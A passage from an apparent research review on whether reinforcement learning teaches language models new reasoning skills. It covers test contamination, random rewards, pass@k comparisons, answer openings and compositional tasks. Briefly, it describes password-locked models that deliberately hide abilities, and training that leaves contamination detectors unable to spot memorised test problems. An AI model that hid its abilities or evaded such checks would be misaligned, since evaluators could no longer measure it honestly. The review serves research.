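Reinforcement learning can hide contamination from other kinds of contamination test too. In *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, Han Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), a different team from the one that trained on a single problem, deliberately contaminated two instruction-tuned models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They added a random half of the problems from each of six benchmarks to the fine-tuning data, along with worked solutions from a stronger model. This raised the Qwen model's average score by 8.8 points more than clean fine-tuning did.

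Han Wang and colleagues then applied ten detection methods, most of which look for unusually high probabilities on text a model has seen. They scored each method by the chance that it ranks a seen problem above an unseen one, so guessing scores 50%. The best method averaged 89.1% on the contaminated Qwen model. All ten methods did worse after a short run of GRPO on clean problems, and worse still as training continued. Much of the benefit of the contamination remained after GRPO, with the contaminated Qwen model 5.0 points ahead of its clean version and the contaminated Llama model 6.3 points ahead of its own.

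The team traced the loss of evidence to the probability ratio and clipping rule in the training objective. A simpler method that trains only on the model's correct answers left seen and unseen problems as easy to tell apart as before, but adding the ratio and clipping to it made them harder to tell apart. In another experiment, the team included the test questions only in the reward stage, without worked solutions. Over a short run this made no clear difference to the scores, so nearly all of the unfair advantage in this set-up came from training on the solutions.

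Kocyigit and Yildirim (2026), in *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination*, planted test problems earlier, during pretraining. They continued the pretraining of four small models, two from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family and two from Google's Gemma 3, on 25 billion tokens of text. For one copy of each model, the first two billion tokens included every test problem from GSM8K and MBPP, a set of programming tasks, five times. The other copy got clean text. The contaminated models scored higher on these tests after reading the problems, but the advantage had almost disappeared by the end of the 25 billion tokens.

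The contaminated models' advantage came back after post-training on clean problems. With either supervised fine-tuning or GRPO, they finished more than two points ahead in almost every comparison, and as much as four points ahead in one. These gaps are close to what chance could produce between two models on a test of this size, and the error bars do not include differences between training runs. The consistency of the gaps across models is better evidence than any single gap.

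GRPO also gave the contaminated models an advantage, though a smaller one, on GSMPlus, a set of altered GSM8K problems, and on a separate set of programming tasks. Supervised fine-tuning raised their advantage only on the tests they had seen. So under GRPO the planted problems seem to have worked partly as extra practice, which also helped the models on problems they had not seen.

Together the two studies show that a model can lose the signs of contamination that detectors look for and still benefit from the contamination. They support the idea that reinforcement learning could bring out test problems stored in Qwen, but they don't show that this could produce a gain of 21 points. Both teams used true rewards, and Kocyigit and Yildirim's effect was five to ten times smaller than that gain. Qwen2.5-Math may have been trained on the problems many more times than their models were, but nobody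 outside Alibaba knows.

### Problems generated after the model

A test that no model has seen would separate recall from reasoning more cleanly. For *Reasoning or Memorization?*, the team wrote a program that generates arithmetic problems called RandomCalculation. It starts with whole numbers from 0 to 100 and fractions, squares and cubes made from them, and joins them with the four basic operations. A problem with ten steps joins two shorter expressions whose steps add up to nine. The team generated 1,000 problems at each length from one to 20 steps. One of the five-step examples is

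45² − (94/6) ÷ ((76/4) ÷ (19/5) − 35³) + 81² ≈ 8586.000365

Exact answers with this many decimals are almost impossible for a language model to produce, so the usual all-or-nothing reward would nearly always be 0. The team used a graded reward instead. With a for the model's answer and b for the true one, it is

reward = 1 − 0.5 × min(|a − b|, 1) − 0.5 × min(|a − b| ÷ |b|, 1)

apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. In the example, an answer of 8586 earns 0.9998, although it ignores the whole middle term, because that term contributes less than a thousandth. An answer of 8587 earns about 0.50, and 9000 earns 0.48.

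They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 of the problems and tested it on the other 300, once with five-step problems and once with ten-step problems. With correct rewards, the average reward rose steadily and eventually passed the untrained model's best result from 16 attempts at each problem. So training did more than make the model's usual good attempts more frequent, at least with that number of attempts. With random rewards or wrong-answer rewards, training was unstable and gave at most small gains, which faded on the ten-step problems. When the team rewarded wrong answers and penalised right ones, performance collapsed.

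Llama 3.1 8B Instruct also improved only with correct rewards, and even then it did not beat its own best of 16 attempts. The team concludes that correct rewards can teach Qwen something, and that the gains from random rewards on MATH-500 came mainly from contamination.

### How generated arithmetic differs from MATH-500

RandomCalculation is unseen, but it also tests a different skill from MATH-500. To solve a competition problem described in words, the model has to find a method, whereas an arithmetic expression already specifies the steps and the model only has to carry them out accurately.

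Qwen2.5-Math-7B's gain on MATH-500 came largely from switching from words to code. That switch should help much less on the long arithmetic expressions in RandomCalculation, because the model would copy the expression into a line of Python and then have to predict the output, which is the same calculation. Random rewards should therefore do little on RandomCalculation if they strengthen a useful habit, as Shao and colleagues propose. They should also do little if they bring out stored answers, so the result counts against neither explanation.

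The team considered another explanation, that Qwen is good enough at math to benefit from noisy training. They argue that this ability should also have helped on the clean problems. But being good at competition problems does not make a model good at long decimal calculations, and the untrained model's accuracy fell as the number of steps grew. Random rewards can also raise scores on unseen arithmetic in other models, as they did at a few of Mao and colleagues' OLMo 2 checkpoints.

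The paper also offers evidence from the model's probabilities. Suppose a token has a probability of 0.85 before an update. With the usual clipping value of 0.2, the upper edge of the band is 0.85 × 1.2 = 1.02. No probability can reach that, so the team argues that random updates push the token's probability upwards on balance. A token with a probability of 0.5 can reach both edges of its band and gets no such push. In a sample of 100 problems, the digits of Qwen's answers on MATH-500 had high probabilities both before and after training, while those on ten-step arithmetic varied widely.

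If this argument is right, it explains why random rewards strengthen what the model is already confident about. It doesn't show where the confidence came from, since a model can also be confident about an easy calculation. The team also found that Qwen's MATH-500 answers changed less with training than its arithmetic answers did (the ROUGE-L similarity between answers before and after training with random rewards was about 0.60, compared with 0.25). That doesn't show where the confidence came from either, because one different digit in a chain of decimals changes everything after it, whether or not the model remembers anything.

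A stricter comparison would use new word problems that resemble MATH-500 in topic and difficulty. LiveMathBench fits that description better than generated arithmetic does, but it is much harder than MATH-500. Before any reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved 7% of LiveMathBench problems and 72.2% of MATH-500 problems under the same settings.

### A search for recall inside the network

In *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, a paper at ICML 2026, the researchers compared the internal workings of Qwen2.5-Math-7B before and after training with corrupted rewards. They began with perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts a piece of text:

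perplexity = exp(−average log-probability of the tokens)

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts a text, and lower is better. It is 2 if the model gives every token a probability of 0.5, and 1.11 if it gives every token 0.9. The team measured it after 50, 100 and 150 steps of training with wrong-answer rewards. On MATH-500, Qwen's perplexity fell on the correct answers but rose on the full text, including the question. For Llama and OLMo 2 models, it rose on both. On LiveMathBench, Qwen's perplexity stayed high. The team interprets Qwen's opposite changes on MATH-500 as a sign that the model had started to recall stored answers directly from the questions while its general grasp of language got worse.

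There are more ordinary explanations. A model that solves more problems, or has learned to put its answers in the expected form, will also give correct answers a higher probability. The full-text perplexity could rise because the training did not include predicting the questions. Shao and colleagues' set-up, which produced the model studied here, had no penalty for drifting from the starting point.

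The team then looked for the layers responsible, among the 28 that process each token in turn. They copied the internal activity of the trained model into the untrained one, one layer at a time, and checked how often this produced the trained model's correct answers. Copying worked well up to layer 20 and much less well from layer 21. From this and other measurements, they proposed that layers 18 to 20 trigger the recall of a stored answer and that the later layers adapt to it.

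To test this, they put the untrained model's values back into parts of those layers in the trained model. The table gives the accuracy on the problems they classed as leaked.

| Model | MATH-500 (%) | MinervaMath (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | 98 | 88 |
| Trained, layers 21–22 reset | 92 | 78 |
| Trained, layers 18–20 reset | 86 | 72 |
| Untrained | 78 | 50 |

Resetting layers 18 to 20 removed more of the gain than resetting layers 21 and 22. Either change had little effect on problems that the model had always solved.

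The team's criterion for a leaked problem is weak because it counts any problem that the model got wrong before training and right afterwards, even if the model had just switched to code or to a readable answer format. The experiment therefore shows only that newly solved problems depend on layers that training changed. Concluding that these layers retrieve memories requires assuming from the start that the new solutions were memories.

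It is also odd that the untrained model got 78% of the leaked MATH-500 problems right, since the label requires it to have got them wrong. The team explains this as contamination that was already active before training. Alternatively, the model may solve many of these problems only some of the time, and have happened to fail them when they were selected. All the scores in the table are even percentages, which would fit a sample of 50 problems. If that is the sample size, the model got six fewer MATH-500 problems right after layers 18 to 20 were reset, and three fewer after layers 21 and 22 were reset.

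A later experiment in the same paper uses 128 newly solved MATH-500 problems. The team trained a small classifier on the activity at layer 19 to recognise suspicious prompts, and halved the activity of 50 neurons in that layer whenever it flagged one. The classifier flagged 79 of the 128 problems, and the trained model then got 19 of the 128 wrong. It flagged no problems in AIME 2025 or LiveMathBench, so the scores there did not change.

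The model had solved all 128 problems before the intervention, so the intervention could only lower the score. Afterward, 109 of the answers were still correct. Taken at face value, this means the shortcut was essential to about 15% of the new solutions. The true share may be higher, because the intervention was mild and the team found that other layers also carry part of the effect.

Results on LiveMathBench, the clean test, give the recall explanation some support, because resetting the same layers made no difference to the newly solved problems. The team attributes the gains there to formatting and to abilities the model already had, partly because the same questions improved with correct, incorrect and random rewards. But this means the team explains the same change from wrong to right by a leak on one test and by existing ability on another, depending on whether it already considers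 the test contaminated.

The team considered MinervaMath contaminated, but the partial-prompt results give little support for that. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced only one of its 272 problems when given the first 60%. Resetting layers 18 to 20 still lowered the score on MinervaMath by 16 points, more than on MATH-500, which suggests that those layers do something more general than retrieve stored test answers. The pattern in the layers is not a reliable sign of contamination. Qwen3-8B, which appears contaminated in the partial-prompt test, showed no similar peak when the team copied its activity layer by layer.

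The researchers could better label leaked problems by using only the model from before reinforcement learning, and calling a problem leaked if that model reproduces its ending. They could then check whether those problems account for the gain and depend on the proposed layers. They did measure partial-prompt scores, and report that the model completed the text of newly solved MATH-500 problems more accurately after training. This is some of their best evidence for recall, because a model that can solve a problem can't necessarily reproduce its wording.

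### Seen but not memorised

The Allen Institute published the training text of OLMo 2, so anyone can check whether it contains a test problem. Anand searched it for a 15-word stretch from the middle of each MATH-500 problem that was long enough, and found 183 of the 346 stretches, typically three times each. Anand also searched for 25-word stretches, which would hardly ever match by accident, and found 77 of 219. Only about 7% or 8% of the stretches appeared in a large sample of ordinary web text, so most of the matches probably come from specialised mathematics data.

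OLMo 2's training data therefore contained a large part of MATH-500, or at least the questions, since the search does not show whether the solutions were there too. Yet random rewards did not raise its MATH-500 score in Shao and colleagues' experiments. It also did poorly on the partial-prompt test in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, which concluded that it had no prior contamination. The corpus search contradicts that conclusion but not the test result, because OLMo 2 had not memorised the text well enough to reproduce it.

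The test's presence in the training data is therefore too simple an explanation for the difference between the model families. Recall could still be the explanation if Qwen2.5-Math's training data included the problems more often or with full solutions, which the partial-prompt scores make plausible. Kocyigit and Yildirim's results also fit this account, since the effect of five copies had mostly faded after another 23 billion tokens of training. But training data that includes the problems more often probably also contains more mathematics, and the model may have learned the methods as well as the answers.

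Memorisation is not enough for random rewards to raise a model's score either. The general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B reproduced 21.2% of MATH-500 exactly, more than five times Llama's rate, and a third of the AMC problems, yet random rewards did not raise its MATH-500 score. It had memorised less than Qwen2.5-Math-7B, so recall may still explain some of the difference in how the two models responded to random rewards. Code may also explain some of it, because working in code helped the mathematics model and hurt the general-purpose one.

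Recall of exact answers also can't explain why Qwen2.5-Math-7B kept its accuracy when Shao and colleagues changed the numbers in familiar questions, because the old answers would be wrong. A memorised method would still work, though, and recall of answers can be hard to separate from recall of methods in practice. When *Reasoning or Memorization?* gave Qwen partial problems, some of the continuations contained valid Python code along with the right answer, so the habit of working in code may come from the same web pages as the memorised problems.

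The MinervaMath results are the hardest to explain by memorised answers alone. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* found that corrupted rewards changed Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score most on MinervaMath and one other test, even though the untrained model could complete almost none of the MinervaMath problems. The paper also reports that the newly solved MinervaMath problems became easier for the model to complete after training, so the original completion test may have missed some stored text. If it did not, the gain on those problems must have come from a change in method or format, which could also have contributed to the gain on MATH-500.

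## Whether the untrained model could already solve the same problems

If reinforcement learning only makes a model use a good method more often, the untrained model should already solve the same problems some of the time. Researchers check this by giving it many attempts at each problem, and the result depends heavily on how many. If the model solves a problem on 2% of its attempts, it has a 73% chance of at least one success in 64 attempts. If it solves a problem on 0.1% of its attempts, the chance is 6% in 64 attempts and 64% in 1,024. A team that stops at 64 will therefore usually conclude that the model can't solve the second problem, even though 1,024 attempts would usually show that it can.

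### Base models catch up when both get many attempts

Yue and colleagues compared base and trained models, allowing up to hundreds of attempts per problem. For mathematics they used Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 base models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, and Qwen2.5-Math-7B, each paired with a version that another group had trained with reinforcement learning. The six mathematics tests ranged from the grade-school problems of GSM8K to AIME 2024. They also tested programming questions, and mathematics questions that include images. The base models got no worked examples in their prompts, which probably lowered their scores.

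With one attempt per problem, the trained models outscored the base models, in some cases by nearly 30 points. With tens or hundreds of attempts, the base models caught up and then passed them on every mathematics test. On MinervaMath, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about nine points ahead at 128 attempts. The pattern was the same on programming and image questions.

A model can improve at one attempt and get worse at many because pass@k averages over problems. Zhilin Wang and colleagues write it as

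pass@k = average over problems of 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

where p is the model's success rate on a single problem. Suppose a test has two problems, and the base model solves one on 30% of its attempts and the other on 2%. Training raises the first rate to 90% and lowers the second to 0.1%. The score at one attempt rises from 16% to 45%, but the score at 256 attempts falls from nearly 100% to about 61%. The base model takes the lead somewhere between the fourth and the eighth attempt.

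Yue and colleagues found that, after training, there were more MinervaMath problems the model solved on nearly every attempt, but also more that it failed on every attempt. In a training run of their own, pass@1 rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell steadily. They tried six reinforcement learning algorithms and found little difference between them. Training with 32 rollouts per problem instead of 8 helped slightly, but the base model still had the higher pass@k at large k. Because the trained model's answers vary less, the team also raised its temperature until they varied as much as the base model's, which closed only part of the gap.

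In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained Alibaba's Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B base models with GRPO on about 17,000 competition problems. They then sampled 512 answers per problem from each model on the 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025.

| Attempts | Qwen3-4B base (%) | Qwen3-4B trained (%) | Qwen3-8B base (%) | Qwen3-8B trained (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.3 | 19.8 | 19.8 | 28.3 |
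| 4 | 20.8 | 29.6 | 27.3 | 42.6 |
| 16 | 31.0 | 39.4 | 38.6 | 50.1 |
| 64 | 43.3 | 51.9 | 50.2 | 57.4 |
| 128 | 52.5 | 57.1 | 58.1 | 60.6 |
| 256 | 61.6 | 61.4 | 68.3 | 66.8 |

The trained models kept a clear lead up to 64 attempts and lost it only at 256. These figures are based on final answers alone, not the working behind them. Guessing would find the right answer within 256 attempts on about 23% of the problems, so some of the late successes of both the trained and untrained models may be luck.

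Even with equal totals, the two models could solve different problems. On AIME 2024, Yue and colleagues found that the base model solved nearly all the problems the trained model solved. They found the same in programming.

They also argued that the base model would write the trained model's solutions anyway. For two AIME 2024 problems, they had each model write 16 answers and measured the base model's perplexity on them. The base model predicted the trained model's answers about as well as the more predictable of its own. Two problems are a very small sample, and perplexity is an average that a handful of tokens barely moves. If the base model gives each token of a 1,000-token answer a probability of 0.9, the perplexity is 1.11. If ten of those tokens had a probability of 0.01 instead, the perplexity would be only 1.16, yet the base model would be more than 10¹⁹ times less likely to write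 that exact answer. Any long text is improbable, so this ratio means little alone, but low perplexity does not show that the base model would make the few choices on which a solution depends.

### Right answers from wrong working

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026) reply in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* that when a base model solves a problem only after many attempts, it often does so by accident. One AIME 2024 problem is to find a bound on the square of a diagonal of a rhombus whose corners lie on a hyperbola. Qwen2.5-32B assumed without justification that the rhombus was a square, misplaced the intersection of the diagonals, and still arrived at the right answer, 480, so pass@k counts the problem as solved.

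CoT-Pass@K counts a problem as solved only if at least one of K attempts has both a right answer and sound working. (CoT stands for chain of thought, the working a model writes before its answer.) There were too many solutions for a person to read, so a second language model checked them. It read each solution three times, and the team reported separate results for solutions it approved at least once, at least twice, and all three times.

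DAPO-Qwen-32B is a version of Qwen2.5-32B trained on 17,000 mathematics problems. By ordinary pass@k, the base model caught up with the trained model and overtook it with more attempts, as Yue and colleagues had reported. By CoT-Pass@K, the trained model stayed well ahead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 at every number of attempts up to 1,024. The gap was larger on AIME 2025, which was held after Alibaba finished the base model.

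Wen and colleagues acknowledge that the checking model makes mistakes. If it wrongly approved 1% of flawed solutions, a problem on which the base model guessed the right answer 50 times in 1,024 attempts would have about a 40% chance of counting as solved. Such errors help whichever model guesses more, so they would probably narrow the gap. Occasional rejections of sound solutions would matter little over so many attempts. The result would be unreliable if the checker systematically rejected the base model's sound solutions because of how they were written. The team read some of the disputed cases by hand and agreed with the rejections.

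Yue and colleagues had also read solutions by hand, and reached the opposite conclusion. They looked at problems that a model solved on fewer than 5% of its attempts. On GSM8K, the base model produced at least one sound solution to 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model to 23 of 25. On AIME 2024, the base model did so for 5 of 6, leaving out one ambiguous case, and the trained model for 4 of 6. GSM8K is an easy test, and six problems are too few to contradict a gap measured on two full exams.

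On other tests, the stricter measure made less difference. Given enough attempts, the base model could solve most MATH-500 and AMC problems with correct reasoning, and reinforcement learning brought no improvement on MinervaMath. A mathematics model already trained on DeepSeek R1's written solutions gained nothing at large K from subsequent reinforcement learning, even by CoT-Pass@K. Wen and colleagues suspect that it had already learned most of what it could have gained from being rewarded for right answers.

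In programming, where a lucky guess almost never passes the tests, the evidence is split. Yue and colleagues found that the model before reinforcement learning caught up with the trained one. Wen and colleagues found that AceReason-Nemotron-7B kept its lead over its starting model, which had learned from R1's solutions, on most versions of the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench. A second trained model, Skywork-OR1-7B, also kept a lead, but only on medium and hard problems. So the training recipe and the difficulty of the benchmark both seem to matter.

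They also offer a reason why rewarding only the final answer could favour sound working. Let α be the chance that sound working leads to the right answer, β the chance that flawed working does, and p the share of rollouts with sound working. With σ for the standard deviation of the rewards, the average GRPO advantage in a large group is

sound working: (1 − p)(α − β) ÷ σ

flawed working: −p(α − β) ÷ σ

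Suppose a fifth of the rollouts are sound, and that sound rollouts reach the right answer 90% of the time and flawed ones 10%. Sound rollouts then get an average advantage of about +1.46 and flawed ones about −0.36. Training favours sound working as long as it leads to right answers more often than flawed working does. Some rollouts must be sound to begin with, because GRPO can only strengthen working that the model sometimes produces. The argument is therefore compatible with the view that training brings out what was already there.

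The effect also stops once every rollout for a problem earns the reward, because the problem then no longer contributes to the training, however good or bad the working is. When Wen and colleagues repeated the training, they looked at problems the model had learned to answer correctly almost every time. For a typical one of these, the checker still found errors in the working of about 30% of the right answers.

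### Abilities that samples do not show

Pass@k overstates a base model's ability when it counts lucky guesses, and understates it when the model has an ability that never appears in its samples. Roger's password-locked models from 2024 are the clearest case of the second error, because the experimenter had put the ability there. Without the password, such a model imitates a weak model, so drawing 1,024 samples would estimate the weak model's success rate very precisely but reveal almost nothing about the hidden ability.

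So a sound solution in a pass@k test shows that the base model had the ability, but failure on every attempt may mean either that it lacked the ability or that the prompt and sampling method didn't bring it out. Password-locked models are an extreme example, because their abilities were hidden on purpose, which pretraining doesn't do.

A milder version occurs when an ability depends on an opening that the model seldom writes. Ordinary sampling mostly produces the model's likely openings, and drawing more samples doesn't raise the proportion of unlikely ones.

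### The first two tokens

Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, fixed the first two tokens of a base model's answer and let it write the rest. Starting Olmo 3 7B's answers with a full stop with two line breaks, then "Okay", raised its score on MATH-500 from 42% to 78%. The Allen Institute's RL-Zero version of the model, trained with reinforcement learning, scored 75%. Starting Qwen3-14B's answers with "Alright" and a comma raised its score from 72% to 87%.

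To find these openings, Sophie Wang and colleagues listed the 20 that the model was most likely to write on 30 MATH training problems, sampled 16 answers after each, and chose the opening whose answers agreed with one another most. Because they did this without an answer key, their choice is less open to the objection against the mock-Latin prompt, which Shao and colleagues found by trying alternatives. Wang and colleagues also tested 500 openings on Olmo, and the one they had chosen scored within 1.1 points of the best.

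The base model sometimes writes the good opening unprompted. Half of Olmo's right answers on MATH-500 began with the full stop and line breaks, compared with 14% of its wrong answers. Given its overall score of 42%, this implies that answers that began this way were right about 72% of the time and the others about 30%. Reinforcement learning raised the likelihood of the full two-token opening from 14% to 65% for Olmo, and from 4% to 58% for Qwen3-14B in the team's own 300-step runs. After the first two tokens, the base and trained models made similar predictions when both continued the same text. Training added little when the opening was in place from the start.

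Answers with the opening average about 6,700 tokens instead of 4,800. Length does not explain the gain, because other openings produced answers about twice as long as these but scored below the base model with no opening. The advantage also held when the team cut all answers to the same length.

An ordinary word can have this effect because of the model's training data. "Okay" begins 83% of the synthetic reasoning examples in Olmo 3's mid-training data. The team repeated mid-training in shortened form, with "okay" replaced everywhere by "chicken". Starting answers with "Chicken" then gave 37.2% on MATH-500, compared with 2.4% for a model trained on the original text. The model had learned to associate the word with the reasoning that follows it in the data. For Olmo 3, then, a large part of what reinforcement learning did was make the model start its answers in a way that leads to a reasoning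 style it had learned in mid-training.

### The later tokens

Zhang and colleagues tested how much an opening contributes on harder problems, using Qwen3-4B and the 120 AIME problems. Training raised the score on these problems from 10.0% to 19.3% in their main run. For this test, they changed how the base model writes without changing its parameters.

The first test used power sampling, which favours whole answers that already have high probability under the base model. If training only sharpened the base model's probability distribution, power sampling should reproduce the gain. On MATH-500 it added 2.4 points, compared with about 13 from training. On the AIME it gave no consistent improvement, and more answers ended in repetition or with no final answer.

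In the next experiment, the base model wrote the answers with some tokens supplied by the trained model. At each step, if both models had the same most likely token, the base model sampled as usual. Otherwise, the trained model's most likely token was used. The trained model supplied about 4% of the tokens, and the score rose to 18.4%, recovering 90.5% of the gain from training (95% interval 77% to 109%). These answers averaged about 6,200 tokens, nearly twice the length of the base model's own, so the trained model supplied roughly 250 tokens per answer. Each of those tokens also changed the text that the base model continued from.

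The table compares the main interventions, with 16 answers per problem.

| How the base model wrote its answer | Pass@1 (%) | Pass@16 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Without help | 10.0 | 30.0 |
| Starting with "Alright" | 13.2 | 35.0 |
| Same start, then its own top token wherever the models disagreed | 14.7 | 36.7 |
| The trained model's token wherever the models disagreed | 18.4 | 43.3 |
| Forced "Wait" after certain section headings | 4.5 | 20.8 |
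| Forced "Wait" and "Re" | 2.3 | 8.3 |
| (Trained model, for comparison) | 19.3 | 40.0 |

The trained model almost always begins with "Alright", and that word alone recovered 35% of the gain. The later tokens added another 5.2 points, or 56% of the gain. When the base model had to use its own most likely token at the same positions, most of that benefit disappeared. So the trained model's specific choices matter, not just the removal of random sampling.

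The trained model also writes "Wait" about 5.7 times per answer, compared with 0.3 times for the base model. Rules that copied this habit by forcing "Wait", or the start of a word such as "Recheck", lowered the score from 10.0% to between 0.3% and 6.3%. A gentler rule that only raised the probability of "Re" left the score roughly unchanged. In a sample of successful answers, three quarters of the borrowed tokens were ordinary content words, and about 2% were opening and pausing words. A checking word is useful where there is something to check, but the rules could not detect those places.

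The experiment with borrowed tokens also bears on the loss of variety that Yue and colleagues described. In 16 answers to one problem, the base model produced 15.6 different openings on average, the trained model 3.2 and the combination 9.7. At 256 attempts, the combination solved 67.5% of the problems and the trained model 61.4%. A mixture that gave 92% of the attempts to the trained model and the rest to the base model solved only 61.5%. The trained model's pass@256 therefore understates how useful its choices were, because its answers were less varied. The combination's 5.9-point lead over the base model could be due to chance.

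The tests of openings and rules covered only one small model. The base model's score varied between 8.2% and 10.3% from run to run, so the 3.2-point effect of "Alright" is modest. Alibaba released Qwen3 in April 2025, after all four contests had taken place, so its training data may include the contest problems. Zhang and colleagues removed from their own training set any problems that duplicated the 2022 and 2023 contest papers, but they could not do the same for Alibaba's.

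An opening recovered about a third of the gain from training in Zhang and colleagues' study, but all of it in Sophie Wang and colleagues' study. The difficulty of the AIME may explain some of the difference, although Wang and colleagues' opening also brought Qwen3-14B up to the level of its trained version on AIME 2024. They trained Qwen3-14B for 300 steps on the MATH training set, while Zhang and colleagues trained for 460 steps on competition problems. The longer run on harder problems may have changed more than how the model begins its answers. If so, matching a lightly trained model with an opening is little evidence that an opening can match a heavily trained one.

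### Knowing when to use a method

The failure of the fixed rules fits an earlier proposal by Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025). In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, they argue that the base model already has reasoning behaviours such as checking a result, going back a step or setting a subgoal, and that reinforcement learning mainly teaches it when to use them.

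To test this, the researchers used a sparse autoencoder to sort the sentences in a trained model's reasoning into 5 to 15 types of behaviour. For each type, they found a direction in the base model's activations that pushes it towards that behaviour. The base model then wrote the answers. Wherever the two models predicted different next tokens, the researchers used the trained model's activations to identify which behaviour should come next, and pushed the base model in the matching direction.

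With models trained by reinforcement learning, guiding the base model this way recovered about 76% of the gap between base and trained model, averaged over four pairs and three mathematics tests, while intervening on only 5% to 12% of the tokens. With models that had learned from another model's written solutions, it recovered about 11%. In a comparison using the same base model, Qwen2.5-32B scored 61% on MATH-500 without guidance, 81.8% when guided by a version trained by reinforcement learning, and 66.4% when guided by a version trained on DeepSeek R1's solutions. The two trained versions scored 95.8% and 97.5%, respectively. Yue and colleagues had found a similar contrast with pass@k, where a model trained on R1's solutions stayed above its base model at every number of attempts.

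Both the timing and the kind of behaviour mattered. For two of the pairs, choosing the behaviour at random cut the recovery from about 77% to between 20% and 28%. Pushing in random directions made the base model perform worse than it did alone.

The 76% average combines different results for small and large models. On the two MATH-based tests, recovery averages about 93% for the two smallest pairs and about 52% for the 7- and 32-billion-parameter pairs. Timing and the base model's own behaviours therefore account for about half of the larger models' gain on competition mathematics. The other half could be new ability or something the method failed to capture. The directions may also contain more than existing behaviours, because the team found them by training the base model to predict the trained model's next tokens.

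### What a success in many attempts is worth at one

When a base model solves a problem with sound reasoning within 256 attempts, reinforcement learning did not have to teach it any missing step. The same is true of the 29 GSM8K problems that Du and colleagues' untrained model solved within 64 attempts. These results are evidence about where the ability came from, but much weaker evidence about usefulness, because someone with a question usually wants one answer.

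On these exams, the trained Qwen3 models were about as accurate in one attempt as their base models would be with four attempts and a perfect way to choose among them. The trained 4B model was right in one attempt 19.8% of the time, and its base model had at least one right answer in four attempts 20.8% of the time. For the 8B model, the figures were 28.3% and 27.3%.

Without a perfect judge, a user could take the base model's most common answer. Zhang and colleagues report this for 16 attempts per problem on each of the four AIME years, and the average accuracy is 16.7%. That is better than the base model's 10.0% with one attempt but below the trained model's 19.3%. The 16 answers also take about eight times as much text as the trained model's single answer. Voting helps only when the model gives the right answer more often than any single wrong one, so it doesn't help when the right answer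 appears once in 256 attempts.

In programming, tests can check the answers, so giving a base model many attempts can replace some of the training, though it takes more compute per question. Elsewhere, a trained model's single attempt falls far short of its base model's many attempts. Yue and colleagues found that, for all six algorithms, the trained model's score at one attempt was more than 40 points below the base model's score at 256.

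## Whether longer training builds skills the model lacked

To show that reinforcement learning taught a model something, an experimenter needs a task the model could not do beforehand. Competition mathematics is poorly suited to this, because nobody outside Alibaba knows what text the Qwen models were trained on, and base models can solve many of the problems given a few hundred attempts. Several teams have therefore invented tasks whose rules appear nowhere in the pretraining text, so the model can't recall an answer. The designer can also lengthen the problems until the model's success rate before reinforcement learning is close to zero, and can choose answers that a model will almost never guess.

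### Combining known operations

In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) built their task from 25 small functions that change a string of characters. For example, func_16 deletes any character that repeats the one before it, and func_15 puts each character between a pair of « » marks. The names are meaningless so that the model can't infer from them what the functions do. A Level 1 problem asks for the output of one function. A Level 2 problem applies one function to the output of another, so func_15(func_16("aab")) is «a»«b». Higher levels nest more functions.

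Training had two stages. In the first, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct learned the functions one at a time. The team showed it the code, collected its correct worked answers, and fine-tuned it on those answers with the code removed from the prompt, so that it had to remember what each function name stood for. For the second stage, the team split the functions into two groups and had the model practise on one with the code still hidden. They tested it on the other group, whose functions it had never practised combining.

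The study compared three kinds of second-stage training. Two used GRPO with a reward for the correct output, one on single functions and the other on pairs. The third was rejection fine-tuning, in which the model imitates its own correct answers to Level 2 problems.

| Second-stage training | Level 2 (%) | Level 3 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO on single functions | under 25 | about 0 |
| Rejection fine-tuning on pairs | 15 | at most 2.6 |
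| GRPO on pairs | 64 | 27 |

GRPO training on pairs of functions also raised accuracy on Level 4 from about 1% to 15%, although the model had never trained on more than two functions at once. On Levels 1 and 2, the starting model caught up when given many attempts, as Yue and colleagues had found on competition problems. But on Level 5, the trained model's lead grew from 4 points with one attempt to about 25 points with roughly a thousand. Yuan and colleagues suspect that earlier studies found no new skills because they trained and tested on problems the base model could already solve, which gave little incentive to learn new ones.

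The model trained on single functions got about 90% of them right. If three such steps succeeded independently, it would have solved about 73% of Level 3 problems (0.9³), but it solved almost none. So it lacked something other than accuracy on single functions. Another language model sorted the Level 3 answers. More than half of those from the models without GRPO on pairs ignored the nesting, and over a third misread it. After GRPO on pairs, no answer ignored the nesting, and most of the remaining mistakes were errors in a single function.

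Whether this is a new skill depends on what Llama could do before the experiment. Its pretraining data included a lot of code, in which nested functions are common. The first stage then fine-tuned it on prompts with only one function, which may have given it a habit of applying only one, and the GRPO stage may have partly undone that habit. Including a worked two-function example in the prompt would have tested this. Yuan and colleagues cite other work in which examples in the prompt improved composition without further training.

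They also tested whether the ability to combine steps carried over to Countdown, a game in which the player does arithmetic on given numbers to reach a target. A model that had learned the basics of both tasks solved 17% of Countdown problems with three numbers. It solved about 20% after GRPO on single string functions, and 35% after GRPO that included pairs of string functions. A model with the same string training but no Countdown basics failed completely. The transfer was weaker on longer problems, and the model solved only about 6% of those with four numbers.

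### Small gains on each step multiply

Zhilin Wang and colleagues trained their models on single steps only, which had not been enough for Yuan and colleagues. Wang's group invented four systems of symbols with their own rules for combining two elements. In one, each element is three letters, and combining two elements adds the alphabet positions of their matching letters, counting from A = 0 and starting again after Z. So A, C, Z combined with B, B, C gives B, D, B. They trained models from the Qwen3, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 3 families for 100 steps of GRPO on 12,800 one-operation problems, and tested them on 800 problems with two to five operations.

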